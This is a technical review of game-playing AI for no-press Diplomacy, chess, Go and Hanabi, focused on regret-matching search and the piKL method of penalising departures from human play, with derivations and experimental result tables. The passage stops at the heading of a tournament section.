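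DipNet was the first neural network to play Diplomacy well. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained it to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. It correctly predicted 61% of individual orders and 23.5% of complete sets of orders for a power. It also beat Albert, the best of the older programs that followed hand-written rules. One DipNet won 29% of its games against six Alberts, while one Albert won 6% against six DipNets.

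Paquette and colleagues then trained a copy of DipNet further by self-play, rewarding it for gaining supply centres and for good final results. Two other groups later tested the same two agents. The three rows below use different measures, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Test by | Measure | Self-play agent alone among six imitators | Imitator alone among six self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
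| Paquette and colleagues | games won outright | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Anthony and colleagues | score, with equal shares in a draw | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Gray and colleagues | score by squared centres | 18.9% | 6.7% |

The self-play agent scored slightly above 14.3% among imitators in both later tests, and Paquette and colleagues found no significant difference between the two agents' overall ratings. These results don't support the Diplodocus paper's claim that self-play made DipNet worse against human imitators.

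Self-play agents cooperated less well than imitators. Paquette and colleagues counted how often a power supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. In games among imitators, 7.4% of support orders went to other powers, and 10.2% of those were effective. Among self-play agents, the figures were 9.1% and 5.3%. Effective support for another power therefore fell from about 0.75% of all support orders to 0.48%. The self-play agents were playing with copies of themselves, so a clash with human conventions can't explain the fall. Paquette and colleagues liken it to the known failure of simple reinforcement learning to discover the benefits of cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

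### SearchBot

SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built at Facebook in 2020, was the first Diplomacy agent to do clearly well against people. It takes its policy and value function from the human games on webDiplomacy and adds a search on every turn, using the regret matching familiar from poker:

1. For each power, SearchBot lists the sets of orders that the imitation policy considers most likely, usually five for every unit the power has. A power with ten units gets 50 candidates.
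2. It treats the current turn as a complete game in which each power picks one candidate. To score an outcome, it lets the imitation policy play all seven powers for two or three more turns and then applies the value function.
3. It runs regret matching for between 256 and 4,096 rounds. In each round every power draws a candidate from its current policy and updates its regrets against the orders that the other six powers drew.
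4. It draws its own orders from the policy of the last round and discards the rest of the calculation.

Each round compares a power's candidates against a single draw from the others, so the work grows with the total length of the candidate lists. Seven lists of 50 make 350 candidates to check per round, compared with 50⁷, or about 780 billion, possible combinations. A turn still took between 2 and 20 minutes on one graphics chip.

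SearchBot joined 116 games on webDiplomacy without revealing that it was a program. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), nearly twice the human average. It ranked 17th among 1,128 players of no-press Diplomacy on the site.

Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses, each playing alone against six copies of a program. Over 35 games per program, the two scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation policy without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. The sample is small, but SearchBot's result is more impressive because the experts had already practised against the two weaker programs. Some of its advantage may still come from the format, since all six copies use the same strategy, which the human mostly doesn't share.

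### DORA

After SearchBot, it was still unclear whether an agent could do without any human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play that begins with random play. On each turn, a proposal network suggests candidate orders, regret matching computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and the agent plays it. The proposal network then learns to predict the equilibrium policy, and a value network learns to predict the equilibrium score.

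An agent that starts at random has to discover good orders without any examples, and good orders can be extremely rare. In one position, only two of Austria's more than four million possible sets of orders would dislodge a French army. DORA therefore takes a promising set of orders, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and repeats this about a thousand times. If the best new version clearly improves on the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates.

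Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the usual rules. Five leading players, including the one ranked first, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for the luck in its own random choices. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games, so DORA was far from a perfect equilibrium. But with only two players there is nobody to cooperate with, and DORA beat the best people without any knowledge of how they play.

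In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA only against other programs. The table gives the lone agent's score, with standard errors of at most 2.6 points.

| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

The bottom row matters more for play among people, and DORA does worse there than in the right-hand column, where it looks unbeatable. Among DipNets, DORA scores above 14.3%, but less than half of SearchBot's score there. Among SearchBots, it scores somewhat below 14.3%. An agent that is merely stronger than another should do well in both tests, as SearchBot does against DipNet, but DORA and SearchBot each do badly among copies of the other.

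Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA from a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. Two agents trained the same way should be about equally strong, so if only strength mattered, both scores would be near 14.3%. As in the matching game, each agent seems to have learned its own conventions.

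Starting self-play from human data changed the picture. Another agent began with networks trained on human games and, throughout training, considered only candidates from a fixed imitation policy. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot scored 0.5% among six copies of it. The advantage shrank as training went on, and it was much smaller for a version that could update its source of candidates. These are the two versions' scores among six SearchBots:

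| Training updates | Candidates from a fixed imitation policy | Candidates from a network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

The decline in the last column is within the margin of error, but the decline in the middle column and the gap between the two versions are too large to attribute to chance. Self-play seems to move an agent away from human conventions even when the agent starts with them.

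Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, had seen a related pattern in 2020. They also started from human imitation and then repeatedly trained agents to respond well to earlier versions of themselves. In games between two of these agents, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, FPPI-2 was clearly stronger. It scored 22.4% against six copies of FPPI-1, while FPPI-1 scored only 4.5% against six copies of FPPI-2. But against six copies of DipNet, which imitates human players, FPPI-1 scored 26.4% and FPPI-2 only 19.4%.

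### Is equilibrium at fault, or the choice of equilibrium?

Human conventions may themselves be close to an equilibrium. In the matching game, "everyone plays left" is an equilibrium, and a self-play agent that has learned "right" fails among people even though its policy is also part of an equilibrium. The agent therefore faces a problem of equilibrium selection, because it has to find the equilibrium that the other players are using. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret DORA's results this way. The best evidence is the low scores between the two DORAs, since no human habits were involved in those games.

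The evidence from DORA is harder to interpret than the matching game. Nobody has shown that six or seven DORAs play an equilibrium, and regret matching doesn't guarantee one with so many players. An unfamiliar player also leads the game into positions that rarely come up among copies of DORA. Its networks have had little training on these positions, and this alone could lower scores. Skill also mattered. An earlier agent trained from scratch without the search for new orders scored 3.5% among SearchBots, and brief further training with that search raised this to 8.0%. To save computation, the seven-player DORA also used smaller networks than the two-player one, so the version that struggled and the version that beat experts differed in more than the number of players.

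Having many players doesn't by itself make equilibrium play fail. Pluribus is evidence of this, and so is an agent described by Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), which followed an exact Nash equilibrium in a three-player game with hidden information and defeated a variety of realistic opponents. These results suggest that equilibrium policies can work with several players when they have little to coordinate.

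Equilibrium search assumes that the other players are also optimising, and people often aren't. Choosing a better equilibrium wouldn't fix this. Gray and colleagues tested the effect with BRBot, a program that uses the same candidates as SearchBot but assumes that everyone else follows the imitation policy and picks the best response. Among six copies of that policy, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. BRBot did worse than SearchBot when its assumption was wrong, scoring 11.1% among six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2% among six BRBots. An agent that knows exactly how its opponents play can do better than equilibrium, but it never knows exactly how people will play.

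SearchBot did well among people with the same kind of equilibrium calculation as DORA and no penalty for straying from human play, probably because human games shape the small game it solves on each turn. The candidate moves for all seven powers are ones the imitation policy rates as plausible. The scores also assume that everyone returns to human-like play after the current turn, so a plan gets no credit if it works only when the others follow a convention that people don't use. These limits leave less room to pick the wrong equilibrium. Gray and colleagues checked whether separate searches reach compatible policies, and found that the average of two such policies was about as close to equilibrium as either one alone.

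Two experiments support this explanation. Against DipNet, SearchBot scored far higher than its own imitation policy even when it considered only two candidates per power, so choosing well between two human-like options accounts for much of its strength. In the training comparison above, the version restricted to candidates from a fixed imitation policy scored about ten points higher among SearchBots than the version whose candidates could drift.

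The protection is incomplete because the imitation policy only determines which orders the search considers. Regret matching starts by giving each of those orders the same probability, however often people choose it. If people in the matching game played left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time, the search would consider both actions and be as likely to settle on right as on left.

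## How does piKL keep search close to human play?

SearchBot's search does not account for how often people choose each candidate order. piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses these frequencies throughout its search. It penalizes a policy for deviating from them, so an unusual order needs a higher expected score to offset the penalty.

### The objective and its solution

Each player in the search maximises

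U(π) = expected score of π − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where τ is the anchor policy, here a network trained to imitate people, and D is the KL divergence. The anchor strength λ sets the price of departing from human play. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and with a very large λ the best policy is almost a copy of the anchor.

Suppose for now that the other players' policies are fixed. Each action a then has a fixed expected score Q(a), and the objective becomes

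U(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The policy that maximises it is

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the score, which gives Q(a) = λ · ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · ln Z. After substituting that into the objective, the anchor cancels out and leaves

U(π) = λ · ln Z − λ · D(π ‖ π\*)

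The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

Comparing two actions makes the formula easier to read:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b)) / λ)

The search starts from the human odds between two actions and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the difference in their scores. If one action scores λ higher than the other, its odds are multiplied by e, about 2.7. If it scores 2λ higher, they are multiplied by about 7.4. An action with zero probability in the anchor keeps zero probability, however high it scores.

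### A worked example

Suppose that in some Diplomacy position people hold with probability 0.70, support a neighbour with probability 0.25 and attack with probability 0.05. The value function estimates expected scores of 0.10 for holding, 0.13 for supporting and 0.20 for attacking.

| λ | Hold | Support | Attack | Expected score | Divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anchor only | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.113 | 0 |
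| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.113 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.200 | 2.95 |

For λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.70 · exp(1) = 1.903, 0.25 · exp(1.3) = 0.917 and 0.05 · exp(2) = 0.369. They sum to 3.190, and dividing each by the sum gives the third row.

People hold 14 times as often as they attack, but attacking scores 0.10 more. At λ = 1 this difference is too small to matter. At λ = 0.1 the agent attacks more than twice as often as people do, although holding is still its most likely choice. The two actions are equally likely at λ = 0.10 / ln 14, or about 0.038, and at λ = 0.01 the agent almost always attacks.

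### All players at once

In a real search the other players' policies aren't fixed, because they respond too. piKL-Hedge, the version for games with simultaneous moves, therefore runs the same penalised procedure for every player, with the player's own anchor policy. In round t, a player's policy is

πₜ(a) ∝ exp( [η · S(a) + t · λ · η · ln τ(a)] / (1 + t · λ · η) )

where S(a) is the total score that action a would have earned in the earlier rounds and η is a learning rate that sets how strongly scores affect the policy. With λ = 0 this is the Hedge algorithm from rock-paper-scissors. (Hedge used regrets there instead of total scores, but the two differ by the same amount for every action, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.) After many rounds the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the exponent approaches ln τ(a) plus the action's average score divided by λ. That is the formula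 for fixed opponents, with the average past score in place of Q(a).

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' agent runs this procedure in a one-turn search like SearchBot's, with up to 30 candidates per power and 512 rounds. It scores each outcome with a value network, without first playing out further turns. At the end, it draws its orders from the average of its policies over all rounds, whereas SearchBot uses the policy from the last round.

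In the matching game, the anchor makes the agents less likely to settle on the wrong convention after one unlucky round. Suppose that two copies run piKL with λ = 0.2 and η = 5, and that people play left 95% of the time. In the first round, each copy plays left with probability 0.81. If both play right, each still plays left with probability 0.57 in the second round, because the anchor outweighs the reward from matching once on right.

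### What the theorems promise

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average policy can stray from the anchor. If W is the range of possible scores and R the player's total regret after T rounds, counting the penalty as part of the score, then

D(average policy ‖ τ) ≤ (W + R/T) / λ

The argument relies on the player always being able to play the anchor policy without penalty. A policy with little regret can therefore stray from the anchor only until the penalty roughly offsets its extra score, which can't exceed W. With a fixed and sufficiently small learning rate, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so R/T approaches zero as T grows. The result holds for any number of players, whatever the others do.

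The limit is loose, however. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the divergence can be as high as 10, which would allow an agent to always choose an order that people choose once in 22,000 times. In the worked example, the divergence at λ = 0.1 was only 0.042. The theorem guarantees that a large enough λ forces human-like play, but experiments are needed to measure how human-like the play is at a given λ.

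The second theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. There the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty, in which neither player can gain more than λβ by changing policy, where

β = ln(1 / probability of the action the anchor considers least likely)

and the larger of the two players' values of λβ counts. In the penalised game neither player gains by deviating at all. Deviating costs at most λβ in penalties, so it can't bring more than λβ in actual score. With the anchor from the worked example, β is ln 20, or 3.0, and λ = 0.01 limits the gain to 0.03. If the anchor gives some action zero probability, β is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

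The convergence proof relies on two players' scores summing to zero, so the theorem doesn't extend to Diplomacy, which has seven players. The paper's introduction describes convergence to a penalised equilibrium without mentioning this restriction. The Diplomacy experiments also used a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, instead of the fixed one in the proofs.

The matching game isn't zero-sum either, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If people play left 95% of the time and λ is above about 0.16, the penalised game still has just one equilibrium, and the human data sets the convention. At λ = 0.2, both players choose left more than 99.9% of the time. Below 0.16, matching is worth more than the penalty, so "both right" becomes an equilibrium again. The early rounds then determine which convention the players settle on, and the anchor only makes the wrong one less likely.

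### Quantal response equilibrium

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, it drops out of the formula, and each player chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q(a)/λ). When all players do this in response to each other, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this idea in 1995 to describe people who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often than minor ones. As λ increases, play goes from nearly perfect to almost random.

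Jacob and colleagues present piKL as a generalisation of quantal response that adds a human-trained estimate of which actions are likely. In the worked example, a uniform anchor with λ = 0.1 would give a policy of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.54, so the player would attack in more than half of such positions. With the human anchor, the player attacks in 12% of them. A quantal response player tends to make mistakes that lose little value, while a player with a human anchor tends to make the mistakes that people make, including some that lose a lot.

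They also tested a uniform anchor in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide coins among several fields, and whoever puts more coins on a field wins it. As λ rose, the policy moved towards the anchor and became more exploitable.

### The penalty inside tree search

Chess and Go programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero already search with a similar penalty, although their designers didn't derive it that way. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one path at a time. At each position along the path, the program follows the move with the highest value of

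Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

N counts the earlier visits to the position, n(a) counts how often the search has tried move a there, and c is a constant. The prior τ comes from a neural network. The second term draws the search towards moves that have a high prior and few earlier tries. When the search ends, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to n(a).

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that these visit shares approximately maximise

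Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(τ ‖ π), with λ = c · √N / (N + number of moves)

They rewrite the selection rule so that the program picks the move with the highest value of Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a), where π(a) is the move's share of the visits so far. Each visit raises that share and so lowers the move's value, which pulls the values of all moves together. When all of them equal the same number α, the shares satisfy

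π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

At that point, shifting a little probability from one move to another no longer improves the penalised objective, so the objective is at its maximum. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) likewise describes the solution as the policy that makes the search values of all moves equal.

Tree search differs from piKL in two ways. Its λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies less on the prior. Its divergence also has the two policies in reverse order, which heavily penalises a policy for giving almost no probability to a move that the prior favours. In the worked example with λ = 0.01, the reversed penalty would give the three actions probabilities of 0.07, 0.04 and 0.90. The two more popular actions would together keep about 10%, compared with about half a percent under piKL.

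*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks that play without search, calls piKL's order the conventional one for keeping a policy near a fixed reference. Jacob and colleagues chose it because it made the theory and programming easier, and in their experience the exact form of the penalty matters less than having one.

### Predicting moves in chess and Go

AlphaZero's prior comes from self-play, so its penalty keeps the search close to the program's own play. Jacob and colleagues replaced that prior with imitation networks. For chess they used the Maia networks, each trained on about 10 million Lichess games. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from the next two years. The search explored only 50 paths per move, which makes λ about c/7.

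The table shows how often the search's first choice matched the human player's move, and how often the imitation network with search beat the same network without it. The win rates come from 1,000 games per setting and count a draw as half a win. The chess columns are for the strongest Maia network, trained and tested on players rated 1900 to 1999.

| c | λ | Chess moves predicted | Chess wins | Go moves predicted | Go wins |
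|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With c = 2, search made predictions of human play more accurate in both games and won nearly nine games in ten. The gains in accuracy were small, but the standard errors were only about 0.1 points. With c = 0.5, search played best but predicted people less accurately than the network alone. Earlier work on Maia found that search made predictions worse, but it used a standard engine's settings, which are chosen for playing strength.

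Imitation alone probably falls short of strong players because they calculate ahead, and two further results fit this explanation. Search helped more with strong players than with weak ones, and the best gain for players rated 1100 was only 0.2 points. It also helped more when players had time to think. For players rated 1900, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

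Strong agents that lack a human prior predict people's moves poorly. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, matched only about 35% to 43% of professionals' moves, depending on the version.

Search plausibly closes much of the gap between Maia and the players it imitates, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test this against people. A program that beats its own imitation network nine times in ten may be stronger or weaker than a player rated 1900.

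### No-press Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used piKL-Hedge in Diplomacy because ordinary tree search doesn't work when all players move at once. They measured how accurately it predicted individual orders in 226 human games. To measure its strength, they played one copy against six copies of the imitation policy for 700 games. They also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, which included imitators, SearchBot, piKL and a version of their own agent that used regret matching without a penalty. They ran a separate pool for each λ.

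| λ | Score alone among six imitators | piKL's score in the mixed pool | Regret matching's score in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |

Jacob and colleagues found that piKL at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy. It also scored 21.1% against six imitators, while another imitator would average 14.3%. But in the mixed pool, this version was far weaker than regret matching without a penalty.

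At λ = 0.001, piKL's accuracy was about 6% higher than that of search without a penalty. It also scored higher against six imitators, with 52.7% compared with 46.2% for regret matching and 46.5% for plain Hedge. The standard errors are 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that lead, even if picking the best of five settings exaggerates it slightly. The lead in the mixed pool, 32.9% to 31.3%, is less certain because each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points.

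In chess and Go, every weakening of the penalty made the program stronger, but in Diplomacy a weak penalty gave better results than none. One would expect this if a Diplomacy player benefits from making sense to the other players or from predicting them well. The experiments don't separate these two benefits, because the search applies the penalty to all seven powers, which makes the agent's own orders more human and also leads it to expect more human orders from the others.

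Two older agents correspond to extreme values of λ. SearchBot uses λ = 0 for all seven powers. BRBot in effect uses λ = 0 for itself and an infinite λ for the other powers, which it treats as pure imitators. In the mixed pool with piKL at λ = 0.001, BRBot scored 16.1% and SearchBot 13.4%, about half of piKL's score or less. But both use older networks, and regret matching did well with the new ones, which suggests that the older networks account for most of the gap.

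Self-play programs were much worse at predicting people. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

### Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints, and they rely heavily on conventions about what a hint implies. The imitation network learned from about 236,000 two-player games. The search assumes the partner follows this network, so it can use the formula for fixed opponents directly.

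Two copies of the imitation network, drawing their actions at random from its probabilities, averaged 8.8 points out of 25. When both players added search, the average depended on λ:

| λ | Average score | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 25.3% |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 56.0% |
| 1 | 22.6 | 60.2% |
| 2 | 21.6 | 62.4% |
| imitation only | 8.8 | 63.6% |

At λ = 10, the pair still averaged 15.2 points, and the search predicted human moves at least as well as imitation did. Much of imitation's low score comes from occasional random blunders. Two copies that always took the network's most likely action averaged 19.7, and search at λ = 10 raised the average to 22.0.

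The gain from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 is easier to explain here than in Diplomacy. Each player's search assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, which is false when the partner searches too. The penalty keeps both players closer to that policy, so the assumption becomes more accurate. When only one player searched, the assumption was correct, and the same penalty raised the average score by only 0.6 points, from 20.6 to 21.2. These tests included no human players, so they show coordination only between copies of the program.

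### Limits of a fixed human anchor

piKL-Hedge looks one turn ahead and leaves everything after it to a value network trained on human games. It can't work out a plan over several turns, such as giving up a centre now to win two later, unless the network already recognises the resulting position as good. Jacob and colleagues leave search over several turns to future work. The list of candidates restricts the search as well.

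Human games therefore shape the agent through the candidates, the value network and the penalty, and all three depend on having enough games. Each Maia network learned from about 10 million games, while SearchBot's networks had fewer than 50,000. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) argues that a small amount of human data can be enough in simulated driving. Its agents learn by self-play over 20 billion steps, with a KL penalty for departing from a fixed imitation policy, and the study trains that policy on different amounts of human driving. Driving may need less data than Diplomacy because its useful conventions are few and come up constantly.

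The anchor also contains human errors, and the penalty discourages departing from them just as it does from conventions. In the worked example, people may attack only 5% of the time because an attack would break an understanding with a neighbour, or because most of them overlook it. A penalty makes sense in the first case, as long as the value network's estimate leaves out the damage to the relationship. In the second case it only lowers the agent's score, which is 0.120 at λ = 0.1, although attacking would score 0.200. The anchor gives attacking the same 5% probability in both cases, so the formula applies the same penalty.

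The researchers set λ by hand, and no single value suited every purpose. In Diplomacy, piKL needed λ = 0.1 to match the accuracy of imitation learning but scored best at λ = 0.001. The right value also depends on a game's scoring scale, so much larger values worked in Hanabi, where scores go up to 25 instead of 1. A fixed λ keeps the agent close to human habits when its possible actions have similar scores and lets it depart from those habits when the scores differ a lot. Diplodocus later replaced the single λ with a distribution over values, and CICERO made the anchor depend on the players' messages.

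### Moving the anchor

Replacing the anchor with the agent's own improved policy and searching again could correct the anchor's errors, but the penalty would then only slow the agent's move away from human play. Suppose the agent does this repeatedly at λ = 0.1, with the scores from the worked example unchanged. Each step multiplies the probabilities by exp(Q(a)/0.1) again, so ten steps give the same result as a single search at λ = 0.01, and the agent attacks more than 99% of the time.

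Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, use this possibility to look for exact equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy to maximise

Σ π(a) · q(a) − α · D(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · D(π ‖ πₜ)

where q(a) is the current expected score of action a. The "magnet" ρ corresponds to piKL's anchor and α to its λ. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ, so that no single step is too large.

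With a fixed magnet, the method approaches the same kind of penalised equilibrium as piKL. Sokota and colleagues prove that its current policy converges exponentially fast in games with a single simultaneous decision, assuming players know their exact expected scores. The proof for piKL gives a slower rate and concerns the average policy, but it also covers players who learn from randomly drawn actions, as the Diplomacy agent does.

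*NashDreamer* (2026) points out that a fixed magnet also leaves the policy exploitable by some amount that further rounds don't remove. Sokota and colleagues therefore tried weakening the pull over time and, separately, letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. In small games such as simplified poker, both variants approached a Nash equilibrium and did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation or better, although CFR+, an improved version of that algorithm, did best. These results are experimental, and *NashDreamer* reports that no proof of convergence is known for either a changing magnet or a weakening pull.

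Moving away from the starting policy does no harm in two-player poker, but in seven-player Diplomacy it can make an agent lose the conventions it started with. Jacob and colleagues also tested the self-play agent that started from human data and kept a fixed source of candidate orders, but trained without a penalty for departing from human play. It predicted 37.8% of human orders, closer to DORA's 29.1% than to the roughly 63% that an earlier imitation network had reached on its own test games.

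## How was a human-regularised agent trained, and how did it do against people?

piKL's search looks only one turn ahead, and a single λ has to serve both for predicting people and for choosing strong orders. Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent, changes both. It replaces the single λ with a distribution over several values, and it improves its networks through self-play in which every search still carries the penalty for leaving human play.

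### A distribution over λ

The search algorithm is DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL. Each player has a list of possible λ values, with a probability for each. In every round of the search, each player draws a λ from the list and then an action from the policy

π(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ) )

where Q(a) is the action's average score in earlier rounds, τ is the anchor policy and κ is a temperature that falls towards zero as the search goes on. With one value on the list, this is ordinary piKL.

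Bakhtin and colleagues interpret each λ as a type of player, so the distribution expresses uncertainty about which type sits in each seat.

Mixing types also makes the search give more weight to possible blunders. In the earlier worked example, people attack 5% of the time although attacking scores best. With the scores held fixed, a player who is equally likely to have λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.01 attacks with probability (0.12 + 0.995)/2, or 56%, as does a player with a single λ of 0.028. Now suppose that in another position people choose a blunder over a sound order 10% of the time, and the blunder lowers their expected score by 0.2. The single λ gives the blunder a probability of about 1 in 11,000, while the mixture gives it about 1 in 135, because the type with λ = 0.1 still blunders 1.5% of the time.

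During the search, all seven powers draw from the distribution, including the agent's own, since the other players don't know its type either. The agent then chooses its actual orders with one fixed, low λ. A high λ helps to predict people, but the agent has no reason to copy their mistakes. The extreme settings correspond to familiar ways of playing:

| λ assumed for the players | λ the agent plays with | Resulting play |
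|---|---|---|
| very high | very high | imitation |
| very high | 0 | best response to imitation |
| 0 | 0 | equilibrium without a penalty |
| 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.0001 | Diplodocus |

An agent can follow a convention even when its own λ is zero. In the matching game, it plays left as long as it expects the others to. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, a pure best response to the imitation policy has two weaknesses: people make fewer gross mistakes than the policy predicts, and the response can overfit to the network's quirks.

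Diplodocus uses the settings in the last row from the second turn on. On the first turn, it assumes values between 0.01 and about 0.32 and plays with 0.01 itself. This makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

The theory extends to the new algorithm. For a player of type λ, total regret after T rounds, counting the penalty, is at most

(W²/4) · min(2 ln T / λ, T · η) + (ln n)/η + a constant

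where W limits the size of any score, n is the number of actions and η is a learning rate. The bound holds with any number of players. For λ = 0.0001 and 256 rounds, the first option in the minimum is about 111,000, so only the second is of any use. In two-player zero-sum games, Bakhtin and colleagues also prove that the players' current policies converge to the penalised game's unique equilibrium, whereas the earlier proof for piKL covered only the average policies.

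### The training loop

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained an imitation policy and a value network on human games from webDiplomacy, as SearchBot's makers had done. The imitation policy became the anchor and never changed again. Copies of both networks went into a self-play loop called RL-DiL-piKL:

1. On each turn, the policy network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each power.
2. DiL-piKL searches among them for 256 rounds, with the fixed anchor in the penalty. The value network scores the position after the turn.
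3. The game continues with orders from the policy of a randomly chosen λ, apart from occasional exploration.
4. The policy network learns to predict the search's policy for a random λ, and the value network learns to predict the expected score that the search found.
5. The updated networks replace the old ones in further games.

If the search gives probability σ(a) to a joint set of orders a, which leads from position s to position s′, the value network minimises

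½ · [V(s) − r(s) − γ · Σ σ(a) · V(s′)]²

where r(s) is any immediate reward and γ is a discount on later ones. The policy network minimises −Σ σᵢ(a) · ln π(a), summed over each power's candidate orders, which pulls its probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the search leads to a position worth 0.20 with probability 0.75 and to one worth 0.40 with probability 0.25. Leaving aside reward and discount, the target for the current position is 0.25. If the network had valued it at 0.21, training raises that value, and a search one turn earlier will favour orders that lead there. Over many games, gains found late in a plan raise the values of earlier positions. The agent can therefore learn to give up a centre now to win two later, although each search covers only one turn.

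DORA used nearly the same training loop without a human anchor. The human-regularised agent did not need DORA's separate search for new orders, because the anchor and the range of λ values already supplied enough variety.

The agent has two versions: Diplodocus-High, which was trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low, which was trained with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both use the same search settings during play.

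### Training with the anchor and searching with it

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games, filling the seats at random from that agent and eight baseline programs. All the agents below have the same network architecture, and the standard errors are about one point.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with the penalty | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with the penalty | 28% |
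| DNVI-NPU | self-play from human networks, with candidates from a fixed imitation policy | 20% |
| BRBot | training as a best response to imitation | 18% |
| DNVI | self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | imitation only, with unpenalised search during play | 14% |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% |

This BRBot is newer than the one in the SearchBot experiments and learned through the same kind of loop as Diplodocus.

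Starting from networks trained on human play helped little by itself, and restricting the candidate actions helped more. The penalty added another eight or nine points. But five of the eight baselines also used DiL-piKL, so the test may favour agents built on the same assumptions.

The agents in the table also search differently during play. To isolate the effect of training, Bakhtin and colleagues gave several agents the same search. Throughout training, they measured each agent's score against six HedgeBots and how well its policy network predicted human orders. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while its predictions stayed accurate. DNVI and DORA did far worse on both measures, and DNVI again drifted away from human play.

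A second experiment replaced unpenalised search with DiL-piKL, which is penalised. This improved the score slightly at most when the networks were trained only on human games, but greatly when they were trained with RL-DiL-piKL, which uses penalised self-play. One plausible reason is that value estimates from RL-DiL-piKL are based on strong, human-like play in later turns, whereas those learned from human games are based on play with more blunders.

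### The tournament

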